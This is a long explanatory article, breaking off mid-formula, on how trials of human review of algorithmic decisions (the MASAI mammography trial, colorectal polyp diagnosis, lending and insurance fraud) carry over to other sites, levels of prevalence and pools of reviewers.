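# Applying the results of human-review trials to other sites, populations and reviewers

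## What does a trial of human review measure?

In a trial of human review, researchers randomly assign cases, such as mammograms, loan applications or suspicious insurance claims, to more or less review. With more review, a person checks each case after an algorithm has scored it. With less, the algorithm decides alone or fewer people check the case. Researchers follow the cases until the correct decisions are known, then count the mistakes in each group. Review takes money and skilled time, and these counts help the people who pay for it judge what they gain.

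The quantity of interest is review value, which is the number of errors that human review prevents minus the number it introduces, per 1,000 cases, compared with letting the algorithm's decision stand. A radiologist can introduce an error by dismissing a shadow that the software rightly marked, or by calling a healthy woman in for a biopsy after the software rightly cleared her. Measuring review value directly requires an automated-only arm, a trial group in which the algorithm's decision takes effect without human review. Few trials have one, and the best-known trial in breast screening does not.

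### The MASAI trial

That trial is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which a team at Lund University ran in southwest Sweden. European breast screening ordinarily uses double reading, in which two radiologists look at each woman's X-ray images and a rule or a panel settles disagreements. If they see something suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal result but before the next screen is due. They tend to be aggressive, and their rate is a standard measure of what a program misses.

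Between April 2021 and December 2022 the team randomized 105,934 women, half to double reading without AI and half to AI-supported reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure. Commercial software, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could switch on marks that pointed to suspicious spots in the image. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

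*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancers found, false alarms and workload for the full trial. The results on interval cancers required two more years of follow-up and appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

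| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the screen finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screen clears. In the AI group, the radiologists found 338 cancers at screening and another 82 were diagnosed later as interval cancers, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420, or 80.5%. The reading workload fell by 44%.

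MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a stated non-inferiority margin. The Lund team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI procedure passed. The confidence interval also contains 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result with the words "Fewer missed cancer cases".

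The margin reflects the judgment of the people who set it. Lång and colleagues chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against reading workload, in a country short of breast radiologists. Applied to the control group's rate, that margin allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. A program with plenty of radiologists might accept only 15%, and the same data would not meet that margin.

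The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Randomization should have put roughly equal numbers of cancers in each group, yet the AI group ended with 420 and the control group with 355. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers found early with AI support. Some of these would have been found at the next screen, and others might never have caused problems. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity, but only finding the first kind early is clearly a benefit.

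Two features of MASAI's design limit what it can show about human review. The AI group got both triage and detection support, and no group got only one of them. The totals are therefore consistent with the marks on the images helping readers find many more cancers while the loss of a second reader caused a few to be missed. Also, at least one person read every woman's images and the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself, so MASAI has no algorithm-only result to compare with the results of human review.

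### Which comparisons have trials made?

MASAI compared one reader using AI with two readers without it, for the roughly nine in ten examinations that scored below 10. A program could cut review further by having people read only the cases that the algorithm flags, leaving the AI-cleared cases (those that the algorithm scores as normal or low risk) unread, or by dropping human review altogether. Each of these options calls for a different comparison from the one in MASAI.

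AITIC, a Spanish study in Córdoba, tested having humans read only the cases that AI rated above low risk. Its abstract, as carried by France's Institut national du cancer, reports that workload fell by 63.6% and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls rose by 14.8%, which failed the study's non-inferiority test. The study was paired rather than randomized, with the same examinations going through both strategies. Women whose images the AI strategy left unread therefore still had the standard human reading, so nobody's care depended on the software's clearance.

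The evidence on AI alone in breast screening is again only paired or simulated. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a paired trial called ScreenTrustCAD in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describes a 2023 study that simulated three workflows, including AI-only reading. Of the three prospective trials of AI-integrated reading in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, only MASAI is randomized. The review pools the three trials to get a detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using the figure because the trials "asked different questions".

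Randomized comparisons of review with no review exist in other fields. The closest in medicine is *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* (2024), a trial of 467 colonoscopy patients at one Canadian institution. In one group, the software classified very small polyps from the camera image without human input. In the other, an endoscopist saw the software's classification and then made the diagnosis. The software alone was right 77.2% of the time and the assisted endoscopists 72.1%, which met the trial's test of non-inferiority. The software's recommendations for when the patient should return also matched those based on pathology more often (91.5% against 82.1%).

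This arm is automated-only for the diagnosis. A laboratory still examined the polyps, since pathology supplied the right answers for both groups. Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, also disputes the scoring, arguing that part of the result looks like an artifact. The endoscopists could choose a third label, sessile serrated lesion, which neither people nor current software can reliably tell apart from a harmless hyperplastic polyp at that size. The software was not given that label, so it could not make the same mistake.

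A large US auto lender went further and let the machine's decision take effect. In the experiment, reported in *Rise of the Machines*, each loan application was sent at random to an automated system or to human underwriters. The machine's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. Because the comparison was with human underwriting, the experiment measures the value of replacing underwriters, which may differ from the value of having someone check the machine. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) came closer to testing such a check in *Machine + Man*. They gave a random half of a group of lenders a slider to adjust a machine-generated credit score, while the other half could not adjust it. According to the summary in *Rise of the Machines*, human discretion improved on the machine a little. Lenders in both halves still made the credit decisions.

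The choice of outcome can also mean that a trial measures something other than the value of review. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied how far customers of a European savings bank followed investment advice given either by AI alone or by AI and a human together. Customers may well follow advice more readily when a banker is involved, whether or not the banker has removed any errors.

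Completed randomized trials have compared one reader with two on a large scale, and have compared review with no review for small polyps and for credit. In breast screening, every randomized group so far has had human readers.

### Review value in four terms

When a trial has an automated-only arm, the value of review is the number of errors per 1,000 cases without review minus the number with it. Applying that value elsewhere requires knowing which effects it combines. A reviewer who looks at an algorithm's output can change the number of errors in four ways.

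| What the reviewer does | Cases per 1,000 where this can happen | Probability | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a true case that the algorithm missed | 1,000 × p(1 − Se) | c | prevents one |
| Cancels a false alarm | 1,000 × (1 − p)(1 − Sp) | k | prevents one |
| Wrongly overturns a correct flag | 1,000 × p × Se | w | introduces one |
| Wrongly overturns a correct clearance | 1,000 × (1 − p) × Sp | u | introduces one |

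Here p is the prevalence, the share of cases that truly have the disease or fraud in question. Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of the algorithm working alone. The other four symbols describe the reviewer, and c has a name of its own, the catch rate. Adding the errors prevented and subtracting those introduced gives the review value V:

**V = 1,000 × [ p(1 − Se)c + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)k − p·Se·w − (1 − p)·Sp·u ]**

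In a hypothetical example, an algorithm with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer. It finds 6 of the cancers, misses 2, and raises about 50 false alarms among the 992 healthy women. A reviewer then catches a quarter of the missed cancers and cancels 80% of the false alarms, but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct flags and 1% of the correct clearances. Review prevents 0.5 missed cancers and 39.7 false alarms, and introduces 0.3 missed cancers and 9.4 false alarms. The review value is a net reduction of about 30 errors per 1,000 women, nearly all of them unnecessary recalls. If the reviewer instead wrongly overturns 5% of the correct clearances, the review value drops to about minus 7.

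The formula counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as one error each, which few people would accept as a basis for policy. Reporting the two errors separately, or giving missed cases an explicit weight, is safer. In the example, review prevents a net 0.2 missed cancers per 1,000 women, and whether that justifies paying a radiologist is a separate question from the 30 recalls.

MASAI provides partial data on these terms. Lång and colleagues broke down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by score. About three-quarters of them (30,464) had scores of 1 to 7, and single readers found six cancers among them. If the program had left those examinations unread, it would have missed at most those six of the 244 cancers that screening found, or 0.15 per 1,000 women screened. (The readers knew the scores were low and may have looked less hard.) The software put 490 examinations in its top band.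 The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have added 301 recalls to the 861 in the whole group. Most of those 301 were presumably false alarms that the radiologists rightly cancelled. Any who did have cancer were correct flags wrongly overturned, and only follow-up can separate the two.

Wrongful overturns are easier to see with polyps because the laboratory result arrives soon. In *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026) followed 754 small polyps for which endoscopists could accept or reject the software's label. When endoscopists rejected a correct "hyperplastic" label, they changed it to "sessile serrated lesion" 29.5% of the time, the same confusion that Rex describes.

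Most trials publish only totals for each group, which aren't enough to work out all four reviewer probabilities. The totals give only two net changes. Review changes sensitivity by (1 − Se)c − Se·w and specificity by (1 − Sp)k − Sp·u. *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024), an early abstract of the Canadian polyp trial, gives figures for adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Sensitivity was 89.7% for the software alone and 85.3% with an endoscopist; specificity was 58.4% and 69.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but taken at face value, the 4.4-point fall in sensitivity fits endoscopists who never catch a missed adenoma and overturn 5% of correct flags. It fits equally well endoscopists who catch half of the missed adenomas and overturn 11% of correct flags. With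 an algorithm that misses more adenomas, the second group would be far more useful than the first. To tell them apart, a trial has to record the algorithm's output, the reviewer's decision and the truth for every case.

### Three questions about one result

MASAI's result is largely right for the trial's own cases. A computer assigned the women at random, and the team traced cancers through the regional registry and patient records. The radiologists had to know which group they were reading for, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

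A separate question is whether the result generalizes, that is, whether it holds for the wider population from which those cases came. MASAI gives strong grounds for generalizing to other women, because it had no exclusion criteria and only 0.2% of those who came for screening opted out. The grounds for generalizing to other radiologists are weaker, because all the reading was done by 16 radiologists at one unit in Malmö. Lång and colleagues name the single center as the trial's main limitation. Radiologists elsewhere in Sweden may differ from those 16, even if the women they screen resemble the women in the trial.

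The target site is the program or place to which someone wants to apply the result. If its cases could not have entered the trial, the estimate has to be transported rather than generalized. Transporting an estimate means using the trial's data and stated assumptions to estimate the effect in a population that was not part of the trial. Those assumptions include statistical conditions that may not hold. Some programs prefer to collect their own evidence. England, for example, has launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

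Four things may differ at a target site, and each enters the formula at a different point.

The women in MASAI were 40 to 80 years old, with a median age of about 54. A program with older women or longer gaps between screens will have a different p. Its cancers may also be easier or harder to see, which would change Se.

The reviewers determine c, k, w and u. Most of the MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they worked in a program that recalls only about 2% of women. Their habits may have changed during the trial. Screening with AI support had found 20% more cancers than double reading after 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software, and perhaps coming to trust it.

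The algorithm sets Se and Sp, and MASAI tested one version of one product on one make of mammography machine. Lång and colleagues expect such technical differences to matter less than differences between radiologists, but they have stored the trial's images so that they can run later versions on them. A new version can also change the reviewer's results. If it stops missing the obvious cancers, the ones it still misses will be harder to spot, and the same radiologist will catch a smaller share of them.

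The workflow determines what the reviewer sees and when. In Malmö the second reader knew the first reader's opinion, and difficult cases could go to a meeting of two radiologists. The team showed readers the risk score in the hope that it would make them more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. A site that hides the score until after the first reading could use the same software and equally good radiologists and still get different values for all four reviewer probabilities.

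## How does the value of review depend on how common disease or fraud is?

Prevalence is the easiest difference at a target site to put into the formula. Suppose a trial has measured how one algorithm and one reviewer perform, and three programs want to use the result. The disease affects 2 people per 1,000 in the first program, 6 in the second and 50 in the third. The algorithm finds 90% of true cases and clears 95% of healthy people. The reviewer catches half of the cases that the algorithm misses and cancels 60% of its false alarms, but also overturns 2% of its correct flags and 1% of its correct clearances.

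| Per 1,000 people | Prevalence 2 | Prevalence 6 | Prevalence 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases that the reviewer catches | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.50 |
| Correct flags that the reviewer overturns | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| **Net gain in true cases found** | **0.06** | **0.19** | **1.60** |
| False alarms that the reviewer cancels | 29.9 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| Correct clearances that the reviewer overturns | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
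| **Net false alarms cancelled** | **20.5** | **20.4** | **19.5** |
| Review value | 20.5 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The gain in true cases is proportional to prevalence, so it is 25 times as large in the third program as in the first. The number of false alarms cancelled barely changes, because it depends on the number of healthy people, and nearly everyone is healthy in all three programs. Because false alarms make up most of the total, the bottom row shows almost no effect of prevalence. But reviewers check about 15,600 people for each extra true case they find at the lowest prevalence, compared with 625 at the highest.

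### When prevalence changes the verdict

The gain in true cases can be written with p outside the brackets:

**Net gain in true cases = 1,000 × p × [ (1 − Se)c − Se·w ]**

The expression in brackets contains only the algorithm's sensitivity and two of the reviewer's probabilities, so prevalence can change the size of the gain but not its sign. Here the expression equals 0.032, or 32 extra cases found for every 1,000 true cases. Review finds more cases than it loses whenever c/w is greater than Se/(1 − Se). For this algorithm the threshold is 9, and the reviewer's ratio is 25. If the reviewer overturned 6% of correct flags instead of 2%, review would lose cases in all three programs. It would also lose cases if the algorithm's sensitivity rose to 97% with the same reviewer, because there would be fewer missed cases to catch and more correct flags to overturn.

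The number of false alarms that review cancels follows the same pattern, with 1 − p in place of p. In the table, both effects favor review, so review helps at every prevalence, whatever weight a program gives to each kind of error. When one effect favors review and the other counts against it, whether review helps depends on prevalence.

Suppose the reviewer is more nervous and overturns 4% of correct clearances instead of 1%. Review still finds more true cases, but it now adds about 8 false alarms per 1,000 people. If a program considers one missed case as bad as 50 false alarms, the extra cases found at a prevalence of 2 per 1,000 are worth only 3.2 false alarms, so review does more harm than good. At 6 per 1,000 they are worth 9.6, and review does slightly more good than harm. The break-even point is close to 5 per 1,000, so two programs with the same software, equally good staff and the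 same values could reasonably make opposite decisions about review because their prevalence differs.

Review can also be more useful where the condition is less common. In the Canadian polyp trial, review lowered sensitivity by 4.4 percentage points and raised specificity by 11.2. If both differences are real and both kinds of error count equally, review would help wherever fewer than about 72% of the polyps are adenomas. If missing an adenoma counts three times as much as wrongly calling a polyp an adenoma, the limit drops to about 46%.

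*Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 article on how diagnostic tests err, gives a similar example with two tests that have the same combined score for sensitivity and specificity. When prevalence rises from 20% to 30%, the more sensitive test makes fewer errors overall and the more specific one makes more. An algorithm with review and the same algorithm without it can be compared as two tests in the same way. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* uses lessons from tuberculosis to argue that testing policies should address each setting's disease and population.

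Scaling a result by prevalence in this way requires two assumptions. First, both the true cases and the healthy people at the new site must resemble those in the trial, so that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Second, reviewers must behave as they did in the trial. If both assumptions hold, the gain per true case carries over even though the gain per 1,000 people does not. In practice, whatever makes a disease more common at one site often also changes the cases and the reviewers.

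### Easy cases and hard cases

Breast cancer is more common among women at a clinic for those who have felt a lump than among women in a screening program, and the clinic's cancers tend to be larger and easier to see. The same test therefore differs in accuracy between the two places, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rarer. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on average in a large sample of diagnostic studies. But an average over many tests is a weak guide to any particular one, so a site should not use it to adjust a trial's figures.

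The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. (The ratio presumably refers to odds, since a percentage could not grow that much.)

A small change in the mix of cases can affect the value of review more than a large change in prevalence. Suppose prevalence is 6 per 1,000 at every site, and the algorithm in the table finds every easy case and half of the hard ones. If 20% of true cases are hard, its sensitivity is 90%, as before. The reviewer still catches half of the cases it misses and overturns 2% of its correct flags, so the net gain from review is 0.19 cases per 1,000 people. At a site where 40% of cases are hard, the algorithm's sensitivity falls to 80% and the gain rises to 0.50. Where only 10% are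 hard, the gain is 0.04. Where 5% are hard, the gain is negative, because the algorithm misses so few cases that the reviewer wrongly overturns more than they catch.

Healthy people vary too. Scars, cysts and earlier surgery can all look suspicious, and a site where these are more common will get more false alarms. If the algorithm's specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the reviewer in the example would prevent a net 33 false alarms per 1,000 people instead of 20. A site can check this fairly easily, because it can see within weeks how often the algorithm flags cases. Learning how many hard cases the algorithm misses takes far longer.

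### Do reviewers miss more when cases are rare?

The second assumption, that reviewers behave alike at every prevalence, conflicts with two decades of experiments on visual search. Jeremy Wolfe, a vision researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. False alarms became less common as targets became rarer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a review of this research.

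A drop in false alarms together with a rise in misses suggests that people can still tell targets from distractors but demand more evidence before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that observers' threshold for reporting a target was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, while their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change reliably. The 95% prediction interval for this shift, the range in which the effect in a new study is expected to fall, ran from 0.1 to 3.5. The average is probably somewhat too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favor striking results. Most of the experiments used prevalences between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, where most cancer screening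 takes place.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They tracked the attention of 60 people searching for rare or common targets, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, asking reviewers to be less strict won't help much.

A higher threshold would change all four of the reviewer's probabilities. A reviewer who needs more evidence catches fewer of the algorithm's misses and overturns more of its correct flags, so c falls and w rises. The reviewer also cancels more false alarms and overturns fewer correct clearances. Suppose that at a prevalence of 2 per 1,000, the catch rate in the earlier example drops from 50% to 35% and wrongful overturns of correct flags rise from 2% to 4%. The gain of 0.06 cases per 1,000 people then becomes a very slight loss, so prevalence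 can change the sign of the effect by changing the reviewer's threshold.

Reviewers might also become stricter because they lose faith in the algorithm. In the three hypothetical programs, about 3%, 10% and 49% of flags are correct. Someone who has dismissed 28 false alarms in a row may not look very hard at the next flag. The share of correct flags also varies among real alerts. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, estimates that 40% to 50% of AI alerts for bleeding in the brain are false among unselected emergency patients, and that the share of false alerts is lower in groups where bleeding is common.

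### What happens with radiologists?

Most laboratory volunteers are students, and professionals might not be affected by prevalence. The evidence from radiology is mixed. David Gur and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no change in the area under the curve, a measure of how well readers separate diseased from healthy cases across all possible thresholds. That measure would stay the same if readers only became stricter about calling a case diseased. Gur's team reanalyzed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings shifted with prevalence, which is consistent with a change of threshold.

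In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays but led them to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the radiologists moved their eyes more when they expected more abnormalities. Half of the images were abnormal in every group, so the experiment tested expectations without exposing anyone to a long run of normal images. Other radiology studies did find lower detection rates for wrist fractures and blood clots in the lungs when these were less common.

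In the most direct test, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary clinical workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

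The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, which is plausible but hard to verify. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is close to impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory study at clinical prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms. The result is good evidence that radiologists in routine screening miss cancers they are able to see, but it is uncertain how much of the 18-point gap is due to prevalence.

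The effect of prevalence also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous white blood cells, experts and novices adjusted to prevalence only when they received feedback. Radiologists rarely receive it, and one who clears a mammogram may learn only two years later, if ever, that the woman had cancer. On this evidence, laboratory experiments with constant feedback would overstate the effect in a clinic, and it is not obvious why the radiologists in Boston showed such a large effect.

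Reviewers respond to the prevalence they experience, which a program may be able to influence. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. One image in five showed a cancerous cell. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had labeled those correctly. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, instead of one in five, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

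Adding more reviewers is a less dependable remedy. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which one cell in ten was cancerous and the average student missed 51% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person has less than a 50% chance of spotting a case, a majority is even less likely to spot it. Breast screening does not usually rely on majority votes. A rule that sends a case to discussion when either of two readers flags it would not have this problem.

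### Prevalence and AI support together

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied a change in prevalence together with AI support at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms from screening between 2010 and 2013, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. The radiologists did not know this proportion. They followed the usual process of double reading and discussion, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The AI used a threshold from an earlier study, set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in routine screening.

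| Who decided | Cancers found, of 379 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, routine screening | 232 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI, half with cancer | 307 | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI, half with cancer | 284 | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 261 | 69% | 96% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how much cancer there was and began to recall women on weaker evidence. That fits the pattern in the table, but different people did the original readings, and they also had access to the women's biopsy histories and reported symptoms. The study radiologists had neither, nor any earlier mammograms for comparison, which probably explains some of their false alarms.

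With AI, the radiologists moved toward the software's own balance of errors. They found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. If AI advice pulls reviewers toward a fixed threshold, the decisions of reviewers who see it might vary less with prevalence than the decisions of those who don't. This is a guess, because the radiologists used the AI only on the set that was half cancers.

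The study also shows that simple scaling can fail badly. Compared with the AI alone, the radiologists using it found 23 more cancers and raised 38 more false alarms. At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, the formula converts those figures to 0.4 more cancers and about 100 more false alarms per 1,000 women, yet Swedish programs recall only about 20 women per 1,000 in total. No screening radiologist would behave as the calculation predicts, and a program that rejected review because of it would be relying on an artifact of a test set in which half the cases were cancers.

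Later experiments on AI support have mostly not addressed this question. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had students search mammograms for added cancers while a computer message advised them, and found that the students relied on the message too much when it was wrong. Every experiment had a prevalence of 10%, so the results cannot show whether over-reliance grows as cancer becomes rarer. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), 46 lay participants diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an AI. When the AI's training data contained too many cases of dengue, a rare disease, participants became worse at judging when to follow its advice. An algorithm trained during an outbreak and used after it could cause the same problem.

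AI also changes prevalence inside a program by sorting cases into lists. With the algorithm from the first table and 6 cases per 1,000 people, about 98 of every 1,000 people the AI flags have the disease, compared with roughly 0.6 of every 1,000 it clears. For a radiologist who reads the two lists separately, prevalence is about 150 times higher in the flagged list than in the cleared one. In Germany, radiologists could use a viewer with a tab that listed only the examinations the AI had tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists tended to read all of those first and then switch software for the rest.

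If the low-prevalence effect holds in clinics, the catch rate will be lowest on the list of AI-cleared cases. A trial that mixed all of the cases together may therefore overstate what review would catch at a site that separates them, even if the two have identical patients. Conversely, a low yield from a separated list does not prove that the cancers were invisible. (Actual counts of cancers caught among AI-cleared mammograms also vary between programs.)

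### Why is the prevalence of fraud so hard to measure?

Fraud reviewers often work only from a list of flagged cases, and the threshold for flagging affects what share of those cases are fraudulent. Suppose a hypothetical insurer has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With a strict threshold, the algorithm flags 1,000 claims, including 300 fraudulent ones. With a looser threshold, it flags 10,000, including 700 fraudulent ones. Investigators would find fraud in 30% of their cases with the strict threshold and 7% with the looser one, although the true rate among all claims is 1% either way. Using 30% as p in the formula would overstate the gain in true cases thirtyfold. Comparing two insurers' investigation results is equally misleading unless both select cases in the same way.

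The true rate of fraud is hard to measure because investigators seldom look at claims that nobody has flagged. In cancer screening, a missed tumor is usually diagnosed later and recorded in a registry, but a successful fraud may never be discovered. Under the strict threshold, 700 fraudulent claims are among the 99,000 that the algorithm cleared. The insurer cannot calculate the algorithm's sensitivity without knowing that number, or the reviewers' catch rate without investigating some of the cleared claims.

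A random audit of cleared claims would help, but a small one would leave much uncertainty. If the insurer investigated 1,000 of these claims at random, it would expect to find about 7 frauds. If it did find 7, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 3 to 14 per 1,000, which implies between 280 and 1,420 missed frauds in total. The algorithm's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 17% to 52%. Even a full investigation may not establish whether a false statement was deliberate.

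Missing information also makes review look more valuable than it is. When a reviewer dismisses a flag, the insurer normally pays the claim and no one investigates further. If the flag was correct, the reviewer has let a fraud through, but the insurer's records show a cancelled false alarm. To prevent this bias, a trial has to send a random share of the dismissed flags for investigation anyway.

People also often use reviewers' decisions to train and test the next algorithm. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the labels from their experiment. When the labels missed more of the cancerous cells, so did the classifiers. They name fraud among the rare events that matter here. Fraud that reviewers overlook would likewise be missing from the measured prevalence and the training data, and a later test against the same records would not reveal the omission.

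The overlooked cases are likely to include new schemes, because the low-prevalence effect seems to apply to each kind of target separately. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening phone game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professionals, and some of the rare items may simply have been harder to see. Still, a fraud reviewer who sees plenty of inflated repair bills could easily overlook the first few examples of a new scheme.

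Unlike tumors, people who commit fraud can adapt to how claims are checked. If they learn which claims the algorithm flags, they can file differently, which lowers its sensitivity. If people believe that nobody checks the claims it clears, more of them may file fraudulent ones, which raises prevalence. A trial that randomly assigns individual claims to review or no review would miss both reactions, because claimants do not know which group they are in. It measures what review catches while people still expect to be checked. An insurer that stopped reviewing all claims would miss the fraud that review catches and perhaps lose some deterrence. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to randomize whole regions or offices, announce the change, and follow claims long enough to see whether behavior shifts.

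## Does a result hold for a different pool of reviewers?

A site that applies a trial's result will nearly always have different reviewers, even if its patients and software are the same. In MASAI, only 16 radiologists read the mammograms of more than 100,000 women. Reviewers differ in how often they catch the algorithm's misses and overturn its correct decisions, so a trial with few reviewers gives an uncertain estimate of how others would perform.

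### Why more cases cannot replace more reviewers

Suppose the radiologists who might do the job have an average catch rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About two-thirds of them then have catch rates between 40% and 60%. If a trial recruits four, its average depends on which four. The standard error from this source alone, meaning the typical distance between the trial's average and the true one, is 10/√4, or 5 percentage points. With 16 radiologists, it is 10/√16, or 2.5 percentage points.

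Chance in the cases adds more error, because the same radiologist will find more of the missed cancers in one batch than in another. If J reviewers share N missed cases equally and one reviewer reads each case, the standard error is √(0.01/J + 0.24/N). (The 0.24 is the average variance of a single hit or miss under these assumptions.)

| Cases missed by the algorithm, in total | Standard error with 4 reviewers | Standard error with 16 reviewers |
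|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| 400 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

With four reviewers, adding cases cannot bring the standard error below 0.05. Missed cases are also scarce. An algorithm that misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women would miss 10,000 only after screening about 17 million women.

If the target site employs four radiologists, their average catch rate also typically differs from the true average, by about 5 percentage points. The typical gap between a 16-reader trial and a four-reader site is therefore about 5.6 points, and 95% of such gaps would be smaller than about 11 points. In the earlier example with a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, review gained 0.19 true cases per 1,000 people. With the same software and patients, that gain would fall to 0.13 if the catch rate were 11 points lower and rise to 0.26 if it were 11 points higher.

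Radiology researchers deal with this problem through multi-reader multi-case analysis, which treats the reviewers as a sample from a larger population, just as it treats the cases. In the usual design, every reviewer reads the same cases under both conditions, for example with and without the algorithm's output. The variance of the average difference between the conditions is then roughly:

**R/J + C/N + E/(J × N)**

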